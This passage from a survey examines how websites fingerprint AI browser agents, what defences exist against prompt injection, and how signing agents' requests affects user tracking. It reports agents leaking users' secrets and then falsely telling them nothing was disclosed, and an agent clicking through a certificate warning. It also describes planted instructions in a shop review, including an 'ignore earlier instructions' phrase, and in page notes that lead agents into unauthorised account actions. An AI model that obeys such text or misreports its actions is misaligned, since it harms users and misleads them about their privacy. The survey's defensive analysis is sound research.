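Some agents have stealth features meant to make them look like ordinary visitors. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) tested how well these features work. In January and February 2026, they sent six agents to their own ten test websites. One site had no protection, seven each had one kind of protection, such as a robots.txt file, a CAPTCHA or one of Cloudflare's tools, and two combined several kinds.

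Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, each completed the task on all ten sites with at least one of the models the researchers tried. The other four agents each failed on at least one site.

Stealth features often increased failures. Browser Use's cloud service failed on two of the nine protected sites in normal mode and on five in stealth mode with the same model. Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, failed on four sites in normal mode, five in stealth mode and three in another mode meant to avoid detection.

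Crawl4AI's stealth mode replaced some of the values its browser normally reports, which produced combinations that people's browsers rarely have. The false iPhones in Eckersley's study had the same problem. Browser Use's result is weaker evidence about disguise. Its stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation, and the researchers found no notable difference in browser traits between the two modes. The addresses alone may explain why it did worse.

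The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise each tool from a single visit, without behavioural data. It had an F1 of 0.54 with IP information, 0.42 with the connection handshake, 0.93 with browser traits and 0.99 with all three. The local agents and the human visitors used the same two computers, so the classifier could not tell them apart by their hardware. But all the human visits came from the research team, and the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same installations. It might do much worse on the varied computers of a railway's customers.

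The lesson about contradictory traits therefore applies to agents too, and a contradiction may be a bigger problem for an agent than for a person. A website that wants to refuse agents only has to detect that the visitor is one, whereas a tracker that detects Brave's noise still has to tell one Brave user from another.

### Behaviour survives a change of browser traits

A website can still recognise an agent by how it uses a page, even if the agent changes what its browser reports about fonts and graphics. In Wang's FP-Agent experiment, behaviour distinguished agent products better than browser traits did. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website that already knows a visitor is an agent can also tell which model is choosing its actions.

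The researchers ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, through the same harness, Midscene.js. The 1,050 tasks came in four sets, two of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two of products to find on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, with their times. The researchers calculated 41 features from each session, such as the average pause between clicks and how far down the page the agent scrolled.

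The classifier's average F1 across the 14 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task set. Random guessing would score about 0.07. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest score was 45%, for the small model GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. The average score was only 0.27 after 10 recorded events, but rose to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

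The results depended heavily on the harness. The researchers also ran six of the models through Browser Use, and a classifier trained on sessions from one harness did about as badly as guessing on the other. Training on both restored most of its accuracy.

The researchers then tried two ways to hide the model. One added random delays between actions. The other gave every model a standard prompt with a fixed procedure, such as starting with one short search and inspecting the results in order. Both greatly weakened a classifier trained on ordinary sessions, but retraining it on delayed sessions largely undid the effect of the delays. The retrained classifier relied less on timing and more on what the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. The table gives the scores for the harness test and for the prompt test, which used four models.

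| Training sessions | Test sessions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | Same harness | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| One harness | Other harness | 0.10 to 0.21 (guessing scores 0.17) |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Original prompts | Original prompts | 0.917 |
| Original prompts | Standard prompt | 0.443 |
| Standard prompt | Standard prompt | 0.955 |

Trackers responded to canvas noise in a similar way, by giving the canvas less weight and using other traits. Retraining also takes a website little effort. Fitting the classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds, so most of the work is collecting new sessions.

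An anti-fingerprinting browser can't remove this signal, because it changes only what scripts can learn about the machine. It can give a script a slightly false canvas image without the user losing anything, but to buy a train ticket, an agent has to send the railway's site its actual clicks and keystrokes in an order that works. Blocking the script that records them would help, but a website can put that script in the same file as the code for its booking form, so that blocking the file breaks the form. The site's server can also time page requests without any script.

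The closest equivalent to Tor Browser would be a harness that makes every model act at the same pace and in the same style. The poor scores across harnesses suggest that a harness shapes much of an agent's behaviour, so this might work, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test it. Such a harness would have to slow fast models to match slow ones, and it could not standardise which links they choose to open.

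Behaviour is also of limited use to websites. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored only 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia, so a website would need training sessions from its own pages. Models missing from the training data were hard to recognise as new. For most of them, the classifier had a better than 60% chance of ranking a session by the new model as more unfamiliar than one by a known model, where guessing would give 50%. When the unknown model was Seed-2.0-Lite, which had the highest score on that first set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier did worse than guessing on three of the four task sets.

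A website could use the result to refuse particular models. An attacker who controls a page could use it to plant instructions known to work on the visiting model. Users therefore have a security reason to make their agent's model hard to recognise, even if they don't mind the website knowing that it is an agent.

### Filter lists and site lists

A filter list works well when a request always has the same purpose. If a hypothetical script, `metrics.example/fp.js`, fingerprints visitors on every site that loads it, a volunteer can judge it once for millions of people without knowing what any of them is doing.

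Whoever writes a site list for an agent has to judge each site before the agent has done anything there. On a shop's site, an agent can do what the user asked or waste the user's money, using the same address and login and perhaps even the same button. Mistakes also do more harm. A tracker that gets past a filter list collects some data, while an agent that goes wrong on a permitted site may make a payment that the user can't recover.

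Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, illustrate the problem with a page from an online shop. The page offers a pair of earbuds for £79 and shows the last digits of the customer's saved card. It also includes a customer review with an instruction to ignore all earlier ones and email a stranger.

Suppose a user has put this shop on the agent's site list and asks the agent to buy the earbuds. The harness finds the address on the list, opens the page and sends the page's text, including the review, to the model. If the model treats the review as an instruction, the outcome depends on what the attacker wrote and which limits the user has set. The table compares how three limits work against different planted instructions.

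| What the planted text makes the agent do | Site list | Check on data moving between sites | Confirmation before purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the user's address to an unlisted site | Stops it | Stops it if the user refuses | No effect |
| Post the user's address in a public review at the shop | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Order a more expensive pair from the shop | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the user notices |

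Taking the shop off the list would prevent all three outcomes, but also the purchase. A shared list of dangerous sites wouldn't help either, because the shop is legitimate and its operators may not have read the review. An attacker could plant the text in one review among millions and delete it an hour later, before anyone reported it.

Ad blocking does help when the planted text is in an advertisement from another company's server, because a filter list can block the request and the model never receives the text. A review on a shop's page comes from the shop's own server with the rest of the page, so a rule that blocks by address can't remove the review without removing the price too.

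### Limits on destination

In 2025, several agents lacked a basic limit that ordinary browsers already had on which sites they would open without a warning. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) ran 15 tests on eight agents and found 30 problems that a user would not have had in the ordinary browser. Six agents showed no warning for a test page on Google's list of phishing and malware sites. The other two, both from Anthropic, inherited the warning from the browser they used.

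A list of known dangerous sites is therefore still worth having, but developers can lose its protection when they turn a browser into an agent. They can also make mistakes in the limits they build themselves. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), a security review, reports a critical flaw in the only security mechanism that Browser Use had.

Perplexity's Comet illustrates that tracker blocking is little indication of how well an agent is controlled. It was the only one of the eight agents with a built-in tool for blocking advertising and tracking requests. Yet it gave no phishing warning, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that it proceeded without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent had for sensitive operations. The products have since changed, so these results are better evidence of what developers can overlook than of how safe each agent is now.

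### Limits on data

Limits on data are meant to stop an agent from carrying what it reads on one site to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind FP-Agent) tested five agents that had handled private data on one page and then visited another containing planted instructions. OpenAI's Atlas wrote the private data on the second page in 99 of 150 runs.

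The team then built SOPGuard, which labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on a different site. In the team's tests, violations fell to zero and running time rose by only 2% to 6%. SOPGuard therefore works against copying between sites, but it does not cover the public review at the shop, where the data never leaves the site.

An agent can also reveal a secret without writing it anywhere. In an example from *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads that its user holds a post in a trade union and then registers the user for an event. It can sign up through one of several organisations or without naming any. If it picks the union, the event's organisers learn of the connection. The user had told the agent not to share personal details, and naming no organisation would have worked just as well.

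The study covered 9,760 sessions with six models and involved no attacker. Agents that had learned a secret revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent falsely told the user that it had disclosed nothing. Leaks are probably less frequent in everyday use, because every test site offered an option that matched the secret and most real pages don't. But the result is a serious problem for any safeguard that only checks what an agent types.

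### Limits on action

Limits on an agent's actions can prevent harm on a site that it is allowed to use. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested such limits on agents logged in to a user's account. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a two-sentence note on the page led the agent to approve another company's access to the account. In another, a planted note led the agent to register an outside address to receive the account's billing data. Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs.

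Hossen then added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise such an approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed 7 of 10 attacks. With the same instruction but a different version of the pages, it completed only 1 of 10, so a written rule that seems to work in one test may fail when the wording of a page changes.

A check outside the model worked much better. Before the agent started, Hossen fixed a list of what the user's task authorised, and the service checked each request against it. For a task that asked only for a summary, the list was empty. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected every one. In 73 other runs the user had asked for the action, and the service allowed it every time.

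This is good evidence for checks that do not rely on the model's judgement, although Hossen controlled both the service and the lists. In everyday use, somebody has to turn a request such as "sort out my billing" into a precise list, and the service has to accept it. *LivePI* (2026) reports a similar result for rules on the user's side. Adding seven custom rules reduced successful attacks on OpenClaw to zero, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote those rules for the sensitive resources in their test environment, such as cryptocurrency wallet credentials. Ordinary users might not know which rules they need.

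Software that tries to recognise planted instructions is easier to add because nobody has to list what is allowed. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that such detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not stop all of them, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account.

### Combining the limits

Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, follows information through the whole task. The shop labels each part of its page to show whether the shop vouches for the text and which sites may receive it. In the earbuds example, the harness would then work as follows.

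1. It shows the model the product's name and price but replaces the review and the card details with placeholders.
2. If the task requires a summary of the review, the harness sends the review to a separate model that can't click or type. The summary stays behind a placeholder too.
3. If the main model asks to read the review itself, the harness reveals it and marks the whole session as open to outside influence.
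4. From then on, the user has to approve any action that could use their account at a trusted site.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker dictates the model's output whenever the model has read the attacker's text. Depending on the model, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, and 5% to 7% succeeded against another safeguard, which hides text written by a site's users but lets some information from it back through. None succeeded against SPIDES. These figures measure how much protection remains when the model fails completely, not how often agents fail in practice, since real models ignore many planted instructions.

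But agents using SPIDES completed only 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, and they needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Someone whose agent completed 20 such tasks a day would face about 37 approval requests. These figures assume an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. A real user might start approving requests without reading them.

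SPIDES would probably not prevent the trade union leak once the main model had read the membership list. It lets the agent send information to any site as long as no untrusted text has influenced the agent, and this leak involves no attacker.

SPIDES also lacks one advantage of blocking. A filter list works without a tracker's cooperation, but SPIDES needs websites to label their pages correctly. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. They add that software could write the labels automatically, though it might make errors.

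### Who can remove a limit

An ad blocker works without outside enforcement because the person who could switch it off is the person it protects. A limit that protects a website lacks this advantage. If a railway wants each agent to buy no more than four tickets, a ticket tout can delete that rule from an open-source harness. The railway can't inspect the tout's computer, so it has to enforce the limit on its own server.

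Cloud agents are a partial exception, because customers can't edit software on the provider's machines. A provider could apply the four-ticket limit to all its customers, and the railway could admit that provider's agents on this condition. But the tout could still move to a different agent.

The agent may also misbehave, which was never a problem with filter lists. When Ukani and colleagues sent Browser Use to a site with an untrusted security certificate, the browser showed a warning, but the model clicked through it to complete its task. An agent that can operate the whole computer might also be able to change the settings that restrict it. The user's limits therefore need to be in software that the agent cannot alter. A rule in the prompt is much weaker protection because it works only if the model follows it.

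### Defaults, small permissions and separate profiles

Supporters of user-side control can reply that blocklists are only one of the ways to protect privacy in a browser. Default settings, narrow permissions and separate profiles also protect people, and all three apply to agents too.

Ukani and colleagues' results show that a developer's defaults can decide how an agent handles cookies when the user has given no instructions about them. Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one test, although rejecting them was just as easy. One version of Browser Use did so on every test page because of an extension it loaded by default. Google's Project Mariner, a research prototype, asked the user instead.

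Limiting an agent's permissions works because nobody has to recognise an attack. An agent that only summarises a page doesn't need permission to approve access to an account, so the software can refuse every such request. Shipped products already do this in part. Chrome, for example, keeps one set of sites that an agent can read and another that it can act on.

Separate profiles reduce what an agent can reveal or misuse. Browser Use opens Chrome with a profile that lacks the user's browsing history and passwords. An agent that isn't logged in to the union's site can't learn that the user belongs to the union, and starting a new session for each task would stop a secret learned in one task from carrying over to the next. But four of the eight agents kept some profile data between sessions, and one of them, Director, didn't tell users about this or let them delete the data.

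A separate profile does not hide pages from the agent's provider. Seven of the eight agents could only use models on someone else's servers, so they sent page contents there. *PrivWeb* (2025) describes a design called AgentSymbiotic in which a small model on the user's machine handles the sensitive steps.

The reply is convincing for user-side control, although these measures can make an agent less useful. It does not help the railway, because the tout can change the defaults, grant every permission and log in.

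### What would settle the question

It is unclear how well users can protect themselves without help from websites. The best results in these tests came from systems that need such help, either labels from the shop or a check by the service. Researchers could measure how much this help matters by giving the same agents the same tasks with different safeguards. One group would have only a site list. Others would add a check on data, narrow permissions or a new session for each task. Two more groups would use SPIDES, one with labels from the websites and one with labels guessed by software on the user's machine.

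The attackers would need to know each safeguard and have time to adapt, as trackers do. Ordinary people who had used the agent for several weeks would have to give the approvals, since testing with an ideal user would hide the effect of fatigue. The researchers would count harmful actions from the websites' own records, because an agent's account of what it did can be false. They would also count completed tasks, since an agent could avoid every harmful action by doing nothing.

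If guessed labels worked almost as well as those supplied by websites, users could control their agents much as they block trackers, without anyone's permission. If guessed labels often failed on permitted sites, websites would have to help protect users from planted instructions.

A separate test could show whether agents can hide their behaviour. Researchers would build a harness that standardises pace and style, run many models through it on many computers, and retrain the classifier on the results. If the classifier's score stayed close to chance, agents could gain the kind of protection that Tor Browser gives people. If the score recovered, as it did after the delays and the standard prompt, websites could still recognise models by their behaviour, whatever the browser reported.

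## Does identifying an agent expose its user to tracking?

Recognising an agent's model or provider doesn't identify its user. A signature that names only a large provider doesn't distinguish the user from thousands of other customers, but a signature unique to one agent lets any website it visits recognise it. Signing doesn't affect other ways users are exposed, such as an agent filling in more of a form than it needs to or an AI company putting trackers on its own pages.

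### How an identifier shrinks the anonymity set

The group developing Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signing agents' requests, does not set out to identify users. IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the group, describes a way for automated clients to prove they belong to a company or developer, or are part of a product. For example, Cloudflare has one signed identity for Browser Run, a cloud browser that many of its customers use. AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth* describes a scheme that identifies each agent separately, with its own key and its own web address for that key. A provider could also give each business customer a key, which would cover everyone who uses that business's agents.

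Suppose the railway's site has 1,000,000 visitors in a month. Of these, 20,000 use one provider's agent, 50 of those share a customer key, and 10 of the 50 share a time zone. The table shows how the anonymity set shrinks as the railway learns more about one visitor.

| What the railway learns | Visitors who match | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The provider | 20,000 | 5.6 |
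| The business customer | 50 | 8.6 |
| The time zone | 10 | 2.3 |
| The agent's own key | 1 | 3.3 |

The customer key gives the railway more identifying information than the provider's name and the time zone combined. All three together give it about 16.6 bits, and one more trait shared by a tenth of users would probably single out the visitor.

An agent's own key does not reveal its user's name. But if the user logs in to a website or pays there by card just once, the site can attach the name to every other visit signed with that key. If it shares the name and key with other websites, they can do the same.

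Two websites can also link their records more easily when fewer people share a key. Suppose each user's agent opens a newspaper's site once a day at a random time. One agent makes a signed visit to the railway's site at noon, and the two sites look for a visit to the newspaper with the same key in the same minute. If the key belongs to the provider, about 14 other users' agents will visit the newspaper in that minute by chance. If it belongs to the customer, there is only a 3% chance that any of the other 49 users' agents will. So if agents often open both sites for the same errand, a match on the customer's key probably comes from one user.

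The Hashed User ID that Cloudflare announced in November is a code for one account behind a shared agent, so it would reduce the set to one. The risk depends on how the provider calculates the code. The provider could combine a secret with the account number and the website's domain, so that the railway and the newspaper receive unrelated codes, just as they receive different canvas images from Brave. If the code were the same on every site, websites could use it like a shared tracking cookie.

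### What the Web Bot Auth drafts say about tracking

An early draft of the protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), specified that a signing key "MUST NOT be tied to a specific human individual". In IETF documents, "MUST NOT" in capitals marks an absolute prohibition. Keys were supposed to represent a role, a company or an automated system.

The September 2026 draft by Meunier and Major no longer contains the ban. It explains that a key tied to one person exposes personal information and makes tracking possible, and that a key for a role or company avoids this, but it leaves the choice to the signer. The practical difference may be small, because a website can't tell from a key how many people use it. But under the old wording, critics could have accused a provider that gave every user a key of violating the protocol, while now they could accuse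 it only of ignoring a warning.

Both drafts advise signers to support changing their keys and to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary. A new key protects users from tracking only if websites can't connect it to the old one. Under the 2025 draft they often couldn't, because an agent could leave out the header that gave its provider's address. The 2026 draft requires the header and treats the address as the agent's identity, so websites can recognise an agent after it changes keys. This continuity is one of the protocol's two stated objectives. It does little harm to privacy when 20,000 users share an address, but if each user's agent has its own address, websites can track the user even if the key changes every day.

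The draft's security advice is hard to reconcile with its privacy advice. It recommends a unique key pair for each automated client so that actions can be attributed, but it also warns against globally unique key identifiers. A provider could follow both by treating its whole service as one client, but it could also cite the security advice as a reason to give every running agent its own key.

Meunier and Major also point out that websites reveal something about their activity when they fetch a signer's public keys. If all of a provider's agents share one address for their keys, a website can store the keys and rarely has to fetch them again, so the request reveals little about any user. If each agent has its own address, whoever hosts the keys can infer from a fetch that the agent has probably just visited that website.

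The draft acknowledges that signing reduces anonymity and says an agent should use another method if it needs to remain anonymous. The main alternative is anonymous tokens, such as those Rescorla and Barnes propose.

### Customer keys at Amazon

Businesses have a reason to want identifiers that distinguish one customer's agents from another's. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, signs all traffic from its AgentCore cloud browser with one key, so a website can't set a rule for one customer's agents. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025) gives the example of FinCo, a financial company whose agents use a supplier's website. The supplier might want to allow FinCo's agents 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts and block all other signed agents. AWS said it planned to introduce customer-specific keys, which would make such rules possible,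 once the protocol was final.

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes the same plan and adds that the method does not identify individual users. That is true of FinCo if hundreds of employees use its agents. But an AWS customer may be a single developer running a personal agent, and then a customer key would identify one person's agent.

AWS does not seem to have made the change by mid-2026. Its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list the signing preview in October 2025 but mention no customer keys up to May 2026. The developer reference page *BrowserSigningConfigInput* describes signing as an on/off setting, with no field for a customer's own key.

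Websites may already be able to link some of these agents' visits through cookies or IP addresses, even when many customers share a signing key. In February 2026, AWS added browser profiles that keep cookies between sessions and proxy settings that can give an agent a stable IP address.

Companies that check signatures for websites could also use customer keys for tracking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) names Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security, which together protect millions of sites. Each could follow a small customer's agents across every site it protects. These companies can already link visits by comparing IP addresses and browser traits, so the keys would mainly make the links more certain and preserve them when an IP address changes.

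### Local and cloud agents

A local agent largely shares its user's fingerprint and IP address, so a tracker that already recognises the user's laptop can link the agent's visits to the user without a signature. A signature would also let the tracker distinguish the agent's visits from the user's own.

A cloud agent can hide its user from websites, but its provider can keep a detailed record of the user's browsing. AWS offers live viewing, logging and session replay for its cloud browser. These features help a business find out why an agent made a mistake, but anyone who obtained the recordings, lawfully or not, could also see what the agent did for its user.

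Even a local agent usually sends page contents to a model on the provider's servers. The table compares what different observers can typically learn.

| Observer | Local agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The user's device, IP address and often cookies | A data-centre machine, until the agent logs in |
| Agent provider | The pages the model processes | Everything the browser loads and does |
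| User's internet provider | The domains visited, and the timing of traffic to the model | The timing of traffic to the agent provider |

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of messages but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them, and these can reveal what an agent is doing. An agent that searches the web produces one burst of traffic during the search and another when it summarises the results. One that creates an image sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large file.

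In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called AgentPrint on these patterns to identify which of 50 agents someone was using. It achieved an F1 score of 0.866. The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used, since a doctor is more likely than a programmer to consult an agent for diagnosing diseases.

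The researchers grouped occupations into 12 categories and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top three guesses. Choosing three categories at random would succeed 25% of the time. The answers were correct for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with more use for language models, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations in the data. They were also correct for 69.1% of 49 real people, based on the agents those people preferred to use. With only 49 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 82%, but even the lower figure is well above chance.

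The study covered specialised agents. Someone who uses a single general agent such as Dots or Muse reveals less through the choice of agent, but AgentPrint could also distinguish five kinds of activity with 94.1% accuracy. An employer or internet provider could observe these traffic patterns whether or not the agent signs its requests to websites. They can't read the signature because it is encrypted. Zhang and colleagues suggest disguising the patterns by adding dummy packets or sending data in batches, but these measures use more data or slow the agent down.

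### Trackers on the assistant's own pages

Users often give agents their tasks in a chat window, which may itself contain trackers. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined the websites of nine conversational AI services and the eight available Android apps in 2026. They identified 44 outside organisations across the services and found at least one advertising or tracking service in each. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with a persistent identifier for the user.

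Many such leaks appear to be unintentional. An ordinary analytics script records the title of each page it runs on. On a newspaper's site, the title is a headline, but an AI service may generate it from the conversation. If a user asks for trains to a cancer clinic, a tracker might receive the title "Trains to the cancer clinic". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) traced many leaks on chatbot sites to this kind of routine collection. It also found that a substantial number of the platforms leaked users' registration email addresses, which let a tracker connect a conversation to a person.

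Some services also gave conversations permanent addresses that anyone could open. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, a researcher says Grok and Perplexity sent such addresses to trackers, including Meta's. A tracker's operator could have used one to read the whole conversation. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner, a critic of the institute's earlier report, points out that the report had no evidence that any operator had done so. The critic also says that only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity leaked addresses that could have given access to a conversation, and that Perplexity appears to have removed one of Meta's trackers in April 2026.

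These leaks can reveal a user's plans before the agent has visited any website, so signing the agent's requests neither causes nor prevents them. A filter list in the user's browser can block known trackers on the chat page, but it can't block data that the AI company sends from its own servers. Refusing non-essential cookies also helps, since Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers started only after the user accepted those cookies.

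AI companies may have a growing incentive to allow tracking. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI ran an advertising pilot with Criteo for free ChatGPT users in the United States in early 2026. Criteo had previously disguised its tracker to reach Safari users.

### Personal details that agents volunteer

An agent can also expose its user through what it types. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested five leading models on 300 harmless tasks in 10 mobile apps. Ordinary apps don't show researchers exactly what an agent enters in each field, so the team built mock apps that did. The agents' most persistent failure was filling in optional personal details that the task did not require. The models also ranked differently when the researchers counted privacy as well as success, so a model that completes tasks well does not necessarily keep its user's details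 private.

If the railway's booking form has an optional field for a phone number, an agent that fills it in removes whatever anonymity a shared key provided. The newspaper may have the same number on file, which would let the two companies match their records without a fingerprint.

The harness could prevent much of this by leaving optional form fields blank unless the user asked it to fill them in, since it can usually detect which fields are marked as required. This would not help if the railway required the phone number without needing it.

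### Recognising people by the sites they visit

People's choice of websites can identify them even after they delete their cookies or change their IP address. In *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) studied two years of browsing data from Japan, covering about 150,000 people on an average day and recorded by a security toolbar for Internet Explorer. They tested whether a tracker that could no longer recognise someone could match that person's new browsing to the old. Their method, which they call behavioural fingerprinting, uses only which sites people visit and how often, not how they type or scroll.

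In this dataset and two smaller ones, people lost an average of 78% to 85% of their anonymity within five page requests, or roughly the first 15 to 60 seconds of browsing. They lost more than 90% within 30 requests. A loss of 85% among 25,000 people still leaves 3,750 candidates, a gain of only about 2.7 bits of identifying information. But sessions varied widely. With a whole day's browsing and 150,000 users, about 8,000 candidates remained on average, yet more than 55% of sessions had fewer than 10.

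Crichton and colleagues calculated that combining this method with browser fingerprints would give an F1 of 0.869 across 100,000 users. They based the figure on their own results and another team's, assuming that people's browsing habits are largely independent of their devices, so no one has yet tested the combination on a single group of people. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) supports the basic finding, reporting that 80% of users could be re-identified across different periods, even with data from a limited set of websites.

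Neither study tested AI agents, so we don't know how well the result applies to them. An agent's visits might reveal less about its user, because the model may choose the sites. If a hundred people ask for the cheapest train, their agents may all check the same three comparison sites. But users still choose the tasks, and some tasks lead to sites that few other people need, such as a small school's website. Crichton and colleagues found that people who often returned to niche sites were easier to identify, so some of the effect probably carries over to agents.

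The method requires an observer that can follow visits across many websites, which the railway can't do alone. An advertising network might be able to, and so might a company that checks signatures for millions of sites. If each agent had its own key, such an observer wouldn't need to analyse browsing habits, because the key would link the visits directly. A key shared by the provider's 20,000 users would only narrow the search to those users.

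### Would signing reduce fingerprinting?

Supporters of signing can reply that it might replace some existing fingerprinting. Websites fingerprint visitors partly to detect bots, often with a canvas script from Akamai, which also checks AgentCore's signatures. Because a signature arrives with the first request, a website could withhold its detection script from a signed agent. The website would then receive the provider's name but not the details of the browser's fonts, graphics and pointer movements.

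Websites could also collect both kinds of evidence. AWS explains that a signed request gets through only if it also passes the website's other security checks. Meunier and Major say one use of the protocol is to correlate an agent's observed behaviour with its signed identity. Ad-tracking companies have even less reason to stop fingerprinting, because the provider's name doesn't tell them who the customer is. Websites would still have to examine unsigned visitors to find agents posing as people.

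For now, websites seem more likely to use signatures alongside fingerprinting than to give up fingerprinting. How much a signature adds to the risk of tracking depends on what the website could already find out. If a site can recognise agent products as reliably as FP-Agent did in Wang's experiment, a provider's signature reveals almost no new information, compared with 5.6 bits in the earlier example. A customer key is a greater risk, because an agent's clicks don't normally show which business is paying for it.

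Cloud providers can make fingerprinting less useful by giving all their browsers the same fonts, screen size and graphics output. In the example, the railway narrowed 50 users to 10 because the cloud browser reported each user's time zone. If the browser reported the same zone for everyone, the group would stay at 50, though some agents might then misread their users' appointment times. Anonymous tokens need similar precautions because a website that can't link two tokens may still be able to link the browsers that present them.

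### Measuring linkability with and without signing

To measure how much signatures help websites link visits, researchers could recruit several thousand people to use agents for everyday errands, with some agents running locally and others in the cloud. A group of cooperating websites would record everything they could observe, and the researchers would know which user was behind each visit. They would train a classifier to link the same user's visits to different sites, first without any signature. They would then repeat the analysis on the same visits with a provider's key, a customer's key or a separate key for each agent added. Since nothing else would change, any improvement in linking would come from the key.

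The score would have to reflect how rare true links are. If 1,000 users each visit the railway and the newspaper once, 1,000 pairs of visits come from the same user and 999,000 do not. Crichton and colleagues discuss a fingerprinting method by Andriamilanto and colleagues that wrongly matches 0.61% of unrelated pairs and misses the same share of true ones. It would find about 994 of the true links, but also about 6,100 false ones, so only one match in seven would be correct. The researchers would therefore need to report the share of matches that are correct and the size of the remaining anonymity set. They would also have to estimate both for larger populations, because a key shared by 50 people in a trial might be shared by 20,000 in practice.

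To find out whether signing reduces fingerprinting, the researchers could send the same agent to thousands of real websites, sign a random half of its visits, and count the fingerprinting scripts that ran. If signed visits triggered far fewer scripts and a provider's key barely improved the linking, signing in the provider's name would probably improve users' privacy. If websites ran the same scripts either way and customer keys made linking much easier, users of small customers' agents would be better off if those agents signed only in the provider's name.
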